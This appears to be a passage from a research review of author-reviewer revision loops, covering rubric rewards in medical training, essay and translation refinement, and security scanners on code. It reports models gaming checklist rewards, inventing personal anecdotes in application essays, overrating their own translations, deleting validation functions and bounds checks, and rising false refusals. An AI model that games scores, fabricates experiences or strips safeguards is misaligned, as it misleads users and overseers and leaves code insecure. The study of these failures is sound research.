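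A likely reason is that, with full feedback, if a revision fixes one item and breaks another, the broken item appears in the next round's comments and the model can repair it. When Chen and colleagues ran several rounds with comments about one missing point, most of the broken points went unmentioned. But Lee and colleagues scored the answers on the same checklist that supplied the comments, so a model could reach 98% even if its prose became harder to read.

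There is also some evidence that narrow requests can be safe. *Another Turn, Better Output?* (2025) tracked models over repeated prompts and found that specific requests reliably changed the intended quality without large side effects, while vague requests often stopped helping or made the output worse after a few turns.

That finding is hard to reconcile with the results on research reports. One possible explanation is that a long report contains many separate points that a revision can drop. Another is that Chen and colleagues checked each point on a list, which catches small omissions that a general judgement of quality could miss.

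### A checklist reward in medicine

Training can show what happens when the pressure on a visible quality is much stronger. In reinforcement learning, a model writes many answers, a judge scores them, and the training process makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. For open-ended questions the judge often uses a rubric, a checklist of criteria with weights. The usual reward is the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets:

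```
reward = (total weight of criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)
```

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the effect of this reward on Qwen3-4B, a small model that answered medical questions. The researchers measured coverage on checklists similar to those used in training, and appropriateness on physician-written criteria not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0.

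The trained model's answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's. In reply to "My baby has a fever", it wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the referral shouldn't be buried in text. Two other judge models that compared answers without a checklist also preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of pairs.

The weighted sum helps to explain this, because points for easy criteria can make up for missing a critical one. Suppose a checklist gives 3 points for telling the user to call an ambulance, the one critical criterion, and 1 point for each of nine minor criteria. An answer that meets all nine minor criteria but never mentions an ambulance gets 9 out of 12, while one that meets the critical criterion and four minor ones gets only 7. A small model may lack the clinical judgement to recognise an emergency, but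 it can easily add a reminder to drink water.

The researchers found this incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recalculating the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as paraphrasing an answer changed it.

They then kept the criteria word for word but changed how the reward combined them. In one version, a group of criteria earned points only if the answer met every criterion in it. In the example above, if the ambulance and four minor criteria form one group and the other five minor criteria form another, the first answer still gets 7 points but the second now gets only 5. Training with these groups left appropriateness at 34.9 instead of 26.0, and having the judge give one score for the whole checklist left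 it at 36.7. Making answers 42% shorter didn't make them more appropriate, and changing the weights didn't help. A penalty for moving away from the original model, similar to the remedy Laidlaw and colleagues propose, worked only by stopping the model from learning.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* therefore attributes the loss in appropriateness to summing the criteria, not to the criteria themselves. Its results only partly support that conclusion. Changing how the criteria were combined recovered between a third and two fifths of the lost appropriateness. The paper attributes much of the remaining loss to its own method, which still adds up the scores of several groups. But a version with a single group, which had no group scores to add up, reached only 36.9. Gaps in the checklists probably contributed too, since no criterion penalised burying the main advice under extra material.

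The effect of this kind of reward on appropriateness, which it left out, also varied by subject. Appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in general dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. The researchers aren't sure why it rose, but they suggest that the writing models may have worked new material into the text instead of appending it.

### Rubrics for academic writing

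Changing the rubric during training can reveal losses that a fixed rubric misses. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write missing sections of scientific papers. An ordinary machine-written rubric always scored the models' sections above the human originals. It rewarded a section for covering the whole paper, while good human authors had left most of that material out. Li and colleagues therefore searched for rubrics that scored expert writing above the current model's, trained the model on them, and searched again for rubrics that exposed its remaining weaknesses.

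The table gives the scores on three successive sets of rubrics, on a scale where the human originals get 10. The model never trained on the third set.

| Stage | First rubrics | Second rubrics | Third rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 8.1 | 10.4 | 8.4 |
| After training on the first set | 11.0 | 7.0 | 8.4 |
| After further training with the second set | 11.3 | 10.4 | 9.6 |

After the first stage, the model had gained 2.9 points on the rubrics it trained on and lost 3.4 on the second set, while its score on the third set was unchanged. Further training returned the second score to its starting level without lowering the first, and raised the third by 1.2 points even though the third set had no influence on the training. A quality outside the reward can therefore fall, stay level or rise within one project.

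Li and colleagues built the second rubrics to find faults in the model they had just trained, so a random sample of other qualities might have fallen less than the drop to 7.0 suggests. But the untrained model had scored 10.4 on the same rubrics, so the first stage did make those faults worse. The recovery suggests that doing well on one set of rubrics doesn't require doing badly on the other. In a small blind comparison on their own papers, the researchers preferred the final model's sections to the original model's by 16 to 2.

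In Li and colleagues' experiments with stories, even a much-improved rubric missed some losses. Training raised the rubric score from 2.8 to 8.2, but average sentence length doubled from 13 words to 27, compared with 17 in the human stories. The number of paragraphs fell from 5.1 to 3.6, further from the human figure of 6.9. Some features, including variation in sentence length, improved without being rewarded. The researchers then added a reward from a simple program that compared such features with human writing. Average sentence length fell to 20 words and the number of paragraphs rose to 5.7, while the rubric score stayed at 8.2, so the high score had not depended on the long sentences.

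Adding the missing quality doesn't always work so well. In *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026), safety and helpfulness were negatively correlated (about -0.88) across different ways of training an agent. Training for both at once produced another point on the same trade-off line. The two are compatible, since some of the models that supplied the training examples did well on both, often by gathering information first and then offering the user options without acting. The training method failed to pick up this strategy, even though the examples contained it.

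Developers can also track other qualities and fix problems between versions. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes fifteen successive versions of a chat model that its developers tuned to be engaging while monitoring false refusals, tone and formatting. False refusals rose temporarily in the fifth and sixth versions. The developers could see the increase because they measured it, so the case provides little evidence about qualities that nobody tracks.

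### Accuracy and legibility

Optimising for correct answers alone can also make the reasoning harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model from the GPT-4 family on school mathematics and rewarded it only for the right final answer. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and many became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution became slower and made more mistakes.

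Kirchner and colleagues then added a much smaller model, the verifier, which learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They trained the larger model in two roles, one writing correct solutions that the verifier would accept and the other writing incorrect solutions that would fool it. The verifier trained on both kinds, so it became harder to fool over successive rounds. By the end, people could check solutions from the first role as well as they could check the model's solutions before training. The model was more accurate than at the start but less accurate than the one trained for correctness alone, a shortfall that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

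Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, tested whether the legibility tax is avoidable. They trained one model to solve problems, then a second to rewrite each solution in a form that a verifier could check, without changing the answer. The solver got 57.0% of the test problems right, and the rewritten solutions got 56.9%. Their version of the older method, in which one model does both jobs, got only 22.3%. That model couldn't reason before writing its proof, which may account for part of the gap. Kim and Lee didn't test the rewritten solutions on people, so the experiment doesn't show whether readers found them clearer.

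This suggests that some apparent trade-offs in a review loop arise because the author model uses the same text to work out its answer and to explain it. The model could instead work out the answer privately and rewrite only the explanation, with a check that the answer hasn't changed.

### From training to a few rounds of revision

The size of the quality losses in these training experiments doesn't carry over to an ordinary review loop. The medical training ran for 300 steps and scored 512 answers in each, about 154,000 altogether, while a loop with four rounds scores about four versions of one draft. Training also changes the model, so the damage affects every later answer. A loop leaves the model unchanged, and the user can return to an earlier draft. In Wang and Huang's terms, training can raise λ, the weight of the evaluation in the model's behaviour, while a loop leaves the author model's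 existing goals unchanged.

However, the damage can start early in training. In one set of medical runs, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 steps and ended at 23.8. A reviewer might also cause damage in far fewer attempts than training does, because it can list the missing items for the author model in the first round, while a model in training has to discover by trial and error that naming another symptom earns points.

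The edits to the medical answers involved no training, so their results apply most directly to review loops. If the two effects are additive, a revision that names one more item and drops the key recommendation would score about 6 points higher, and a rule that keeps higher-scoring versions would accept it. But the experiment doesn't show how often an author model would write such a revision on its own. An author model that recognises an emergency would probably keep the advice to call an ambulance even if the reviewer ignored that advice.

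Loops may also quickly run out of improvements that the reviewer can see. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) describes a system for mental health support in which a judge model checks each reply and a second model revises it. Most of the improvement came from the first revision, and allowing up to four produced no statistically significant further gain. This limits how much the reviewer can change the text, but it doesn't make extra rounds safe. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem about omitted attributes is about a process that optimises until it settles, but the losses in the research reports appeared after a single revision.

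Training experiments are therefore most useful for identifying which qualities are at risk. Before running a loop, a designer can make the same kinds of edit to a few drafts, such as adding an empty mention or deleting the main point, and see how the reviewer's score changes. If deleting the main point does not lower the score, only the author model's own judgement protects it. The same check works for prompts that pursue a single goal in code.

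## Essay experiments scored by human readers

Most of those experiments relied on checklists or model judges, which are weak at measuring voice, depth and other things that readers value in an essay. Pan, He and colleagues (2024), in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, instead paid people to score every version of the essays that a review loop produced. (Jane Pan led this study. Alexander Pan led the social media experiment.)

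### Five rounds on college application essays

Pan and colleagues started with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model played both author and reviewer, with a different prompt for each role. In each of five rounds, the reviewer scored the essay and commented on it, and the author rewrote it. Each new version replaced the old one, whatever its score. The researchers ran the loop once with GPT-3.5 in both roles and once with GPT-4 in both.

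The rubric had four items, each scored from 1 to 10: Conventions (grammar and punctuation), Depth (the development and originality of ideas), Details (vivid description) and Style (the writer's voice and organisation). It also had an overall score. The author model, the reviewer and the human raters all used this rubric, so any disagreement between them isn't due to different criteria.

Three people from a pool of 23 rated each essay. All 23 were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. No rater saw more than one version from the same loop, so raters couldn't reward a version just for looking more polished than the one before.

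With GPT-3.5, the reviewer and the raters gave the original essays similar overall scores. The reviewer's scores then rose well above the raters' and levelled off, while the raters' scores fell in the last round. Both sets of scores kept rising only on Conventions. On Depth, Details and Style, the raters' scores stopped improving after the first round or fell in the last few. Pan and colleagues published these results as curves, so the exact size of the fall isn't available.

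With GPT-4, the reviewer still scored the essays higher than the human raters did, but the gap was smaller, and the raters' scores rose in the later rounds instead of falling. Pan and colleagues suggest that stronger models may be less prone to the problem, although two models are weak evidence for a trend.

The study includes two full sets of drafts and comments. In the GPT-3.5 example, a student describes failing to get a choral speaking team to turn up for practice. The original ends with a joke that casually mentions the team's later top-three finish. After first-round comments requesting more reflection and sensory detail, the rewrite replaced "I felt a shadow enveloping me" with a sentence about overwhelming disappointment. The second rewrite added two sentences about what the experience had taught the student. The fourth added two more and dropped the joke, which no comment had mentioned.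 The reviewer then raised the essay's Style score from 8 to 9.

The third round of the same example shows how noisy the reviewer's scores were. The reviewer's critique had included no requests for changes, and the author model returned the essay word for word despite an instruction not to copy. The reviewer then scored the unchanged essay two points lower for Details and one point lower for Depth.

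In the GPT-4 example, the original is a short piece of general advice about happiness. The reviewer's feedback called for personal anecdotes. The author model added a passage about a lonely semester at college and, a round later, one about a cheerful lawyer friend called Lisa, neither of which was in the original. The reviewer's feedback on both additions was positive, and its final scores were 10 for everything except Details, which got 9.

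Invented experiences are a serious fault in a college application. The reviewer couldn't detect this one because it knew nothing about the applicant's life, and the human raters couldn't because each saw only one version, so their scores didn't measure truthfulness either. The critique also caused the invention, since the reviewer asked for something the author model could only make up.

### The same reviewer without the history

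GPT-3.5's inflated scores could mean that it was unable to judge depth or style. To check, Pan and colleagues had the same model score each essay without the earlier drafts and comments, and kept these scores out of the loop. They stayed close to the human scores, which suggests that the inflation came at least partly from the drafts and comments the reviewer had seen inside the loop.

The researchers also varied how much history each role saw. The author model and the reviewer each saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gives four combinations. They ran all 23 essays through each, for 92 loops per model. With GPT-3.5, the gap between the reviewer's scores and the raters' depended on whether the two roles saw the same history:

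| | Author model saw one earlier round | Author model saw three earlier rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer saw one** | clear gap | no statistically significant gap |
| **Reviewer saw three** | no statistically significant gap | larger gap |

The total amount of history can't explain this pattern by itself. The gap was smaller when one role saw three rounds and the other saw one than when both saw one, even though there was more history in total. Pan and colleagues attribute the pattern to shared history, which leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. They also point out that the two roles are the same model and so probably fall for the same shortcuts, but this can't fully explain the pattern, because the reviewer without the history was the same model too.

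The result is easy to overstate. The gap can shrink because the reviewer becomes stricter, even if the human scores stay the same, so a smaller gap doesn't mean the essays are better. Also, with only 23 essays per combination, a real gap could fail to reach significance.

The third reason is that the history-free reviewer may have been unable to tell a deep essay from a shallow one. Pan and colleagues report its overall scores but not its scores for Depth or Style, and it could match the human average across many essays without being able to make that distinction. Later evidence makes this plausible. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, tested models on 4,729 pairs of texts for which people had already chosen the better-written one. Guessing would get 50% right. GPT-4o got 41%, or 54% after seeing five examples, and the reasoning model o3 got 64%. These models saw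 no history that could mislead them, so at least some of their errors came from a lack of skill.

### Why the study is only an indirect test

Pan and colleagues studied whether a reviewer's scores drift away from human judgement. They instructed their reviewer to judge depth and style as well as grammar. They didn't compare it with a reviewer limited to grammar, so we can't tell from the study whether narrower comments would have done more harm.

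The study also has no comparison loop that rewrites essays without critique, so the rewriting itself, rather than the critique, could have caused the fall in the human scores. The prompts make this more likely, because they required the reviewer to suggest improvements even to a well-written essay and the author model to make real edits every time. A loop that could stop early or keep the previous version might have avoided the decline in the last round.

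The ratings are subjective too. Three raters per essay is better than one, but people often disagree about such qualities. Park and Han's readers, for example, showed low agreement on creativity. *The Effects of Incremental Instruction Delivery on Language-Model Creative Writing* (2026) also reports low reliability for three raters comparing 50 pairs of texts. Both of Pan and colleagues' models are now several generations old. Their study is still good evidence that a reviewer's scores can rise while readers see no improvement, but it is weaker evidence that the critique caused the decline.

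### Self-bias in refinement

In *Pride and Prejudice*, published earlier in 2024, Xu, Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap in translation. They studied self-bias, which they define as how much a model overrates its own output. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba and three other languages with limited training data, then marked the errors in their own translations and revised them for up to ten rounds. A revision replaced the previous translation only if the model itself scored it higher.

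GPT-4's and Gemini's scores for their own translations rose over the ten rounds, but an automatic measure that compared the translations with human ones showed no real improvement. A graduate student who checked samples from three models reached the same conclusion. On a scale from -25 to 0, GPT-4 overrated its Yoruba translations by 8.1 points at the start and 14.6 after ten rounds. The loop therefore left accuracy about the same, although a separate automatic measure showed that the translations became more fluent and easier to understand.

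One Yoruba sentence was about four-month-old mice that were no longer diabetic. GPT-4's first translation described four rats without diabetes that had developed it. After two revisions, the translation still described rats developing diabetes. GPT-4 scored it as free of errors, but the human score was -11 for both versions.

In this experiment the reviewer saw only the original sentence and the latest translation, so a long shared history can't have caused the inflated scores. A better explanation is the reviewer's lack of skill in Yoruba, combined with the acceptance rule. Keeping only higher-scoring revisions selects for scores that are high by chance (the regressional form of Goodhart's law), which would inflate scores even if the reviewer had no preference for its own work.

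When Xu and colleagues replaced the model's own comments with those of a scoring program that could see a correct translation, quality rose steadily over five rounds. The program gave only the place, type and severity of each error, and the models had to work out the corrections themselves, so the author model wasn't what had limited the translations. Self-bias was also smaller in larger models of the same family. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, still lists self-bias as a source of flawed feedback.

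*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) gives more direct evidence that context can hide a model's skill. Tsui placed the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished answer. The 14 models tested were on average only about a third as likely to correct the error when it appeared to be their own. However, when Tsui took errors that models had made naturally and presented them as a user's, the models caught only 4% to 11%, so changing the context wasn't enough for most natural errors. Apparent authorship also can't fully explain Pan and colleagues' results, because their prompt told the reviewer that the essay was the user's.

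Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, tested a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6, on 30 pieces of code, documents and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Reviews were scored by F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. A review in a fresh session, given only the text, scored 28.6%. A second review in the session that had produced the text scored significantly lower, at 21.7%. A single review in that session scored 27.1%, which was not significantly worse than the fresh review. Song had originally reported that the fresh review was clearly better than the single review too, but withdrew the claim after finding that one set of records couldn't be verified. The remaining evidence suggests that a second review in the same session is a poor use of a round, though a single review there may do little harm.

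A fresh reviewer also lacks information, such as the requirements that a software design has to meet. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) examined eight tools, seven of which describe a review step. Four of those seven prescribe a fresh context, and one uses the discussion that produced the draft. For an essay, the compromise would be to show the reviewer the user's request and the original draft but not the earlier comments. In the GPT-4 example, a reviewer who had the original and was told to look for invented facts could have checked whether Lisa appeared in it.

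### Later essays and stories

Newer experiments with human readers have mostly used a separate reviewer and a single round of revision, and their results are better. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu trained a small model to score writing, using paragraphs from before and after professional writers edited them. They then took 100 drafts by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, had a model produce 20 edited versions of each, and discarded every version that scored below its draft. Nine professional writers, without a critic's comments to guide them, ranked each original draft alongside its highest-scoring edit and a randomly chosen edit. The highest-scoring edits had an average rank of 1.58 (1 is best), the randomly chosen edits 2.09 and the original drafts 2.26.

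The random edit had also passed the filter, so a strict acceptance rule alone brought only a small gain, while choosing the best of 20 brought much more. This is evidence against the concern that strong selection on an imperfect score will do harm, at least when the reviewer has learned from experts and the edits replace only faulty phrases. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that the scores were informative mainly when they differed a lot. An individual writer agreed with the scoring model 55% of the time when two texts were within half a point and 80% when they were more than three points apart. A loop that accepts tiny improvements is therefore relying on very little information.

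*CraftAlign* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to the comparison that Pan and colleagues lacked. Its reviewer estimates 304 features of a story, such as how it reveals information and how it ends, and finds the changes that would make it more like human fiction. A separate model then rewrites the whole story once. For each of 20 stories, eight people read five versions and picked the two that seemed most human.

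| Version | How often readers picked it |
|---|---|
| Story by a human author | 73.8% |
| Rewrite with the reviewer's guidance | 45.6% |
| Rewrite with only a general instruction to sound human | 30.6% |
| Rewrite with randomly chosen guidance | about 26% |
| Original machine-written story | 24.4% |

Rewriting with the general instruction raised the rate by about 6 points, and the reviewer's guidance added another 15. Random guidance did worse than the general instruction, so specific comments helped only when they were good. Yang and colleagues also measured side effects in a separate test with three other editing models. Between 13% and 14% of the features the reviewer hadn't targeted changed, whether the editing model received the reviewer's guidance, random guidance or none. Most of these changes therefore came from rewriting the whole story, not from the comments. The figures don't show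 whether the changes made the stories worse, and the readers judged only how human a story seemed, not how good it was.

The quality of comments mattered for student essays too. In *FeedEval* (2026), education experts compared 300 pairs of essays that a very small model had revised. They preferred the version based on better feedback 70% of the time. They didn't compare either version with the original, so the worse feedback may have harmed the essays or just helped them less.

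Evidence over many rounds is scarcer and less encouraging. In *Writing as a testbed for open ended agents*, Gooding, Lopez-Rivilla and Grefenstette (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o propose improvements to documents and apply them in batches. The models often accepted edits that human experts judged poor as readily as the best ones. They also tended to add and elaborate, while human editors more often cut and simplified. Gooding and colleagues argue that small errors accumulate until the document drifts from what its author meant. The study had no separate critic, so this looks more like damage from rewriting than the effect of a narrow reviewer. Johnson (2025), in *The allure of iterative improvement loops (AI experiments)*, reports a similar case. Gemini revised a blog post ten times, and Johnson thought the second and third drafts were the best.

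Several recent studies use different models as author and reviewer, or run for several rounds, but lack the human comparison needed to detect a loss like the missing joke in the choral speaking essay. Valdivia and Burelli (2026), in *Improving Collaborative Storytelling with a Multi-Agent Framework Based on Large Language Models*, had a small model write children's stories and revise them over five rounds for five different reviewers. Every reviewer's scores went up. The reviewers checked whether each story used the character, place and other elements listed in the prompt, and nobody tested whether the stories became more fun to hear. In *LLM Review*, nine students rated stories from the loop but none that the same model had written in one pass. *MaRGen* (2025), a system for writing market reports, reached perfect reviewer scores for clarity and layout within four rounds, and its developers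 judged the later reports better after a brief look.

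## Code experiments with scanners and tests as reviewers

Code is easier to score than essays because software can count security flaws, run hidden tests or measure a function's complexity. An experimenter can therefore track a quality the reviewer ignores through every round without hiring readers. The reviewer is often software too. A security scanner, for example, searches code for patterns that often indicate a flaw, such as a database query that includes whatever the user typed. *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes the usual loop, which runs until the scanner reports nothing or the budget runs out. A scanner's limits as a reviewer are unusually clear because its rules determine what it can detect.

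### A scanner that rejects revisions

Chen, Bian and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied research reports, came closest to testing whether a narrow reviewer harms a quality it can't detect. Their paper, *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS*, started with 24 small programs, half in Python and half in Java, for tasks such as checking logins and querying databases. Each program had working defences and its own tests. A model revised each one ten times in response to one of four kinds of request: add features, make it faster, make it more secure, or a vague request.

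Chen and colleagues compared safeguards in a loop where GPT-5-Nano, a small model, was the author model. In one version, the reviewer was Semgrep, a widely used scanner, which was used only to reject revisions that produced new warnings. Other versions required the program's tests to pass, or required both passing tests and no new warnings. Claude Opus 4.5, which played no part in the loop, then looked for security defects outside the scanner's rules, such as missing defensive code. The table shows how many runs ended with more problems than they began with, and how many lines of code the model added or deleted in total.

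| Acceptance rule | More serious scanner warnings | More hidden defects | Lines changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 11.5% | 12.5% | 71,998 |
| No new scanner warnings | 0% | 20.8% | 71,348 |
| All tests pass | 10.4% | 22.9% | 40,977 |
| Tests pass and no new warnings | 0% | 12.5% | 39,590 |
| Full system with "semantic anchors" | 0% | 2.1% | 58,216 |

The scanner rule worked perfectly by its own measure, but hidden defects increased in more runs than when the loop accepted everything. The test rule did slightly worse. Combining the two rules brought the share of runs with increased hidden defects back to 12.5%, which is consistent with a broader reviewer doing less harm.

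But the numbers are small. The scanner results imply that Chen and colleagues did 96 runs per rule. If they checked all 96 for hidden defects, the number of runs with hidden defects rose from 12 to 20, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time (two-sided p = 0.12). They may have checked only 48, because every hidden-defect rate corresponds to a whole number of runs out of 48, which would be an odd coincidence if they had checked 96. With 48, the number rose from 6 to 10, and the p-value is about 0.27. The runs also share the same 24 programs, so they aren't fully independent. The result is a reason to repeat the experiment with more programs, but it doesn't establish that the scanner rule caused harm.

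The counts of hidden defects also depend on one model's judgement. Chen and colleagues required the model to give line numbers and defect types, and they compared counts for the same program before and after, which should cancel out some of its bias. They confirmed three examples by hand but don't report how often the model was wrong.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the author model may treat a clean scan as proof of safety and attempt larger rewrites, but their figures don't support this. The model changed almost the same amount of code under the scanner rule as with no rule, and the tests-only rule had the most hidden damage with far fewer changed lines. If the effect is real, selection could explain it better. Scanners mostly react to code that is present, so adding a feature can set off a warning, but deleting a safety check usually can't. Rejecting revisions with new warnings could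 therefore leave a larger share of deletions among the accepted ones. In the worked model of the acceptance rule, this would be a negative correlation between the visible and the blind quality. Chen and colleagues could test this by comparing the accepted revisions with the rejected ones.

### The deleted validation function

In one of the confirmed examples, the author model was asked to "simplify the code" of a program that protects a database against malicious commands. It deleted a function called validate_user_input, so the program no longer checked the user's text before using it. Neither Semgrep nor a second scanner, CodeQL, reported a new problem, because the remaining code still sent the text to the database separately from the command, which is the standard defence. In another example, the model was asked for better performance and replaced specific error handling with an empty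 block that silently discards errors. In the third, it was asked for an administrator shortcut and created a way around the permission checks.

In all three cases the user's request prompted the harmful change and the scanner failed to catch it. This explains how hidden defects can increase while scanner warnings do not, but not why the defects would increase more often with a scanner than without one, since a loop that accepts every change would have accepted these too.

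The full system is designed to expose such losses. Before each revision, it searches the program for security-relevant code and records it as a list of semantic anchors. It finds some anchors by name, such as functions that begin with "validate" or "sanitize". It finds others by tracing how user input reaches a risky operation, which can reveal a protective function with an unusual name. The system also looks for typical defensive patterns and for rules that a type of program should always follow, such as keeping database commands separate from user text.

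A revision has to pass the tests, add no scanner warnings, stay within a limit on changed lines and keep the important anchors. If the model moves a protective function, it can request that the anchor move too, and the system checks that the new code gives the same protection. After a rejection, the model receives a description of what went wrong and tries again. In the simplification example, the system identified the validation function as an anchor and rejected its deletion.

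With the full system, hidden defects increased in only 2.1% of runs, down from 20.8%. That drop is unlikely to be due to chance, whether Chen and colleagues scored 48 runs or 96. It's less clear how much of it the anchors caused. Chen and colleagues tested the system with some parts removed, but they report only scanner results for those versions, so the limit on changed lines and the explanations of earlier failures may have contributed. The anchors also protect the kind of defensive code that the judge looked for. The result is therefore good evidence that a loop can protect a quality once someone has identified it, but it doesn't show that other qualities were safe. The stricter rule also had a drawback, as the system completed only 77% of the requested revisions.

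Much of the damage in the study occurred without any acceptance rule. Chen and colleagues ran three models through the ten rounds and had the judge count reliability faults, such as unfinished functions and unreleased resources. These faults increased in 42.5% to 52.5% of runs, depending on the model, while serious scanner warnings increased in only 4.2% to 10.5%. These loops had no narrow reviewer, so the faults came from the rewriting or the requests.

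### A goal without a reviewer

*Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (Shukla, Joshi and Syed, 2025) helps separate the effect of rewriting from the effect of a narrow goal. The researchers took 10 pieces of C and Java code that scanners and experts had found free of vulnerabilities, and had GPT-4o revise each one ten times without a reviewer. They varied only the type of prompt, which asked for speed and efficiency, new features, better security or just "better" code. After every round, they checked for vulnerabilities with several scanners and by hand.

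| Prompt | Vulnerabilities found | Of these, critical |
|---|---|---|
| New features | 158 | 29 |
| Efficiency | 124 | 37 |
| Unspecified improvement | 67 | 14 |
| Security | 38 | 7 |

The unspecified prompts are the closest here to rewriting without a narrow goal, so they give a rough baseline. Asking for efficiency nearly doubled the number of vulnerabilities, while asking for security almost halved it. Asking for new features produced the most vulnerabilities, but a program that does more has more places for something to go wrong, so that result is weak evidence about trade-offs.

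In one of the efficiency runs, a function initially handled memory safely. In the first round, GPT-4o removed the bounds checks, which stop a program from reading or writing beyond the memory it has set aside. By the seventh round, it had written its own memory manager, which sometimes used memory after releasing it. Removing the checks clearly traded safety for speed, because each check takes time. The faulty memory manager is a less direct consequence of pursuing speed, since a careful programmer could write one that is both fast and safe.

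Chen and colleagues found a different pattern with the same model. When GPT-4o revised their programs without safeguards, scanner warnings of any severity increased in 38.2% of the runs that asked for better performance and in 44.5% of the runs with a vague request. The programming language may explain part of the disagreement. Python and Java check bounds automatically, but in C the programmer has to write the checks, so a model can delete them to make a program faster. About 40 of the 57 extra vulnerabilities that Shukla and colleagues found under efficiency prompts were memory faults. Speed and security therefore seem to compete when the code contains a safety measure that the model can remove to make the code run faster.

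Security prompts did harm as well. They improved security on balance in only 27% of rounds, mostly in the first three, and later rounds tended to introduce subtler faults, such as misused encryption libraries. The starting code had no known vulnerabilities, so it could only stay the same or get worse. This fits the prediction that rewriting hurts good drafts most. (The often-cited figure from this study, a 37.6% rise in critical vulnerabilities after five rounds, can't be a comparison with the original code, because a percentage rise from zero has no meaning.)

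### Damage that the scanner can see

If rewriting itself breaks things, it should also break qualities that the reviewer checks. In *Does Fixing Break Security?*, Agyekum and Santos (2026) measured how often this happens in files that set up cloud servers, storage and permissions. A model wrote each file, a scanner called Checkov ran a list of security checks on it, and the model received the errors and tried again, up to five times. The loop kept every revision, even if it was no better. Agyekum and Santos tracked 30 of these checks through 5,968 runs and counted a regression whenever a file passed a check and its next version failed it.

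At least one regression occurred in 13.8% of runs. This count includes ambiguous cases, where a check applies to several parts of a file and passes for some but fails for others. For example, a file might set up two encrypted storage areas, and the next version might leave one of them unencrypted. Regressions occurred in 3.3% of runs under a stricter count, which includes a check only if it went from passing everywhere to failing everywhere. The stricter count avoids false alarms but misses real damage, such as the one unencrypted storage area. The true rate probably lies between the two.

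The regressions seem to be side effects of rewriting. No error message called for weakening a check that was already passing. In 79% of the steps with a regression, the model had restructured the file by adding, removing or renaming components, and had dropped security settings in the process. Steps with a regression changed 140 lines on average, compared with 54 for other steps. In runs where the system looked up documentation for the model, models that changed more lines also had more regressions. Mistral Large typically changed 32 lines per step and had regressions in 33% to 41% of runs, while Gemini 2.0 Flash changed 8 lines and had them in 2% to 5%. However, all of the regressions in these two models were ambiguous cases, and neither model had any under the strict count.

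The loop still improved visible quality overall. It fixed more checks than it broke, which raised the average share that passed from 73% to 83%. Of the 2,639 regressions, 36.6% later returned to passing, most of them in the next round. As with Lee and colleagues' full-checklist feedback, the next report lists whatever the model broke. Some of these repairs didn't last, and checks on access permissions were especially likely to pass, fail and pass again.

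Nothing similar happens for a quality outside the scanner's rules. A rewrite can remove a useful comment or a sensible backup schedule as easily as an encryption setting, but if the scanner doesn't check for it, no later report will mention the loss. The formula that Yang, Zhang and colleagues derived for self-correction can illustrate the difference, if only visible properties get repaired. Here b is the share of intact properties that each round breaks, and c is the share of broken visible ones that it repairs:

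```
visible:  v_(t+1)  =  v_t·(1 - b)  +  (1 - v_t)·c
blind:    u_(t+1)  =  u_t·(1 - b)
```

If everything starts intact, b is 2% and c is 40%, then after five rounds about 96% of the visible properties are intact and 90% of the blind ones. After ten rounds the figures are 95% and 82%. The visible properties settle at a stable level, while the blind ones keep declining. (The percentages are illustrative, not estimates from the study.)

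In this model, the properties the reviewer can see don't compete with those it can't, and the critique does no damage, because a loop that rewrote the file without critique would lose just as many of the unseen properties. The reviewer's narrowness matters only because a broader reviewer would have noticed those losses and prompted repairs. An experiment would therefore find no difference in these losses between the narrow reviewer and no critique, but it would find one between the narrow reviewer and a broader one.

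Agyekum and Santos tracked only Checkov's own checks, so their study provides no direct evidence about qualities that Checkov doesn't measure. An experimenter could easily get such evidence with the same set-up by leaving half of the 30 checks out of the feedback, still measuring all of them, and comparing how often the hidden and reported checks break and recover. A repeat should also use newer models, since both models in the study date from 2024 and may restructure files more than current ones do. Agyekum and Santos also ran each configuration only once.

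### Scanners combined with tests

A security scanner doesn't check whether a program works. An empty function has no vulnerabilities, so a model could pass the scan by deleting code the program needs. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review of methods for improving machine-written code, reports that evaluations relying only on scanners overestimate security by a factor of 7 to 21, and that 37% to 60% of the programs they count as secure don't work.

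The same review found that when a model revised its code in response to a scanner, correctness held steady or rose mainly in systems that also rejected revisions for failing tests or lowering an overall score. Researchers mostly hadn't measured correctness in systems without such a rule, and where they had, it sometimes fell. The abstract for one of these systems, AutoSafeCoder, reports no loss of functionality, but a table in the same paper shows that fewer programs passed their tests.

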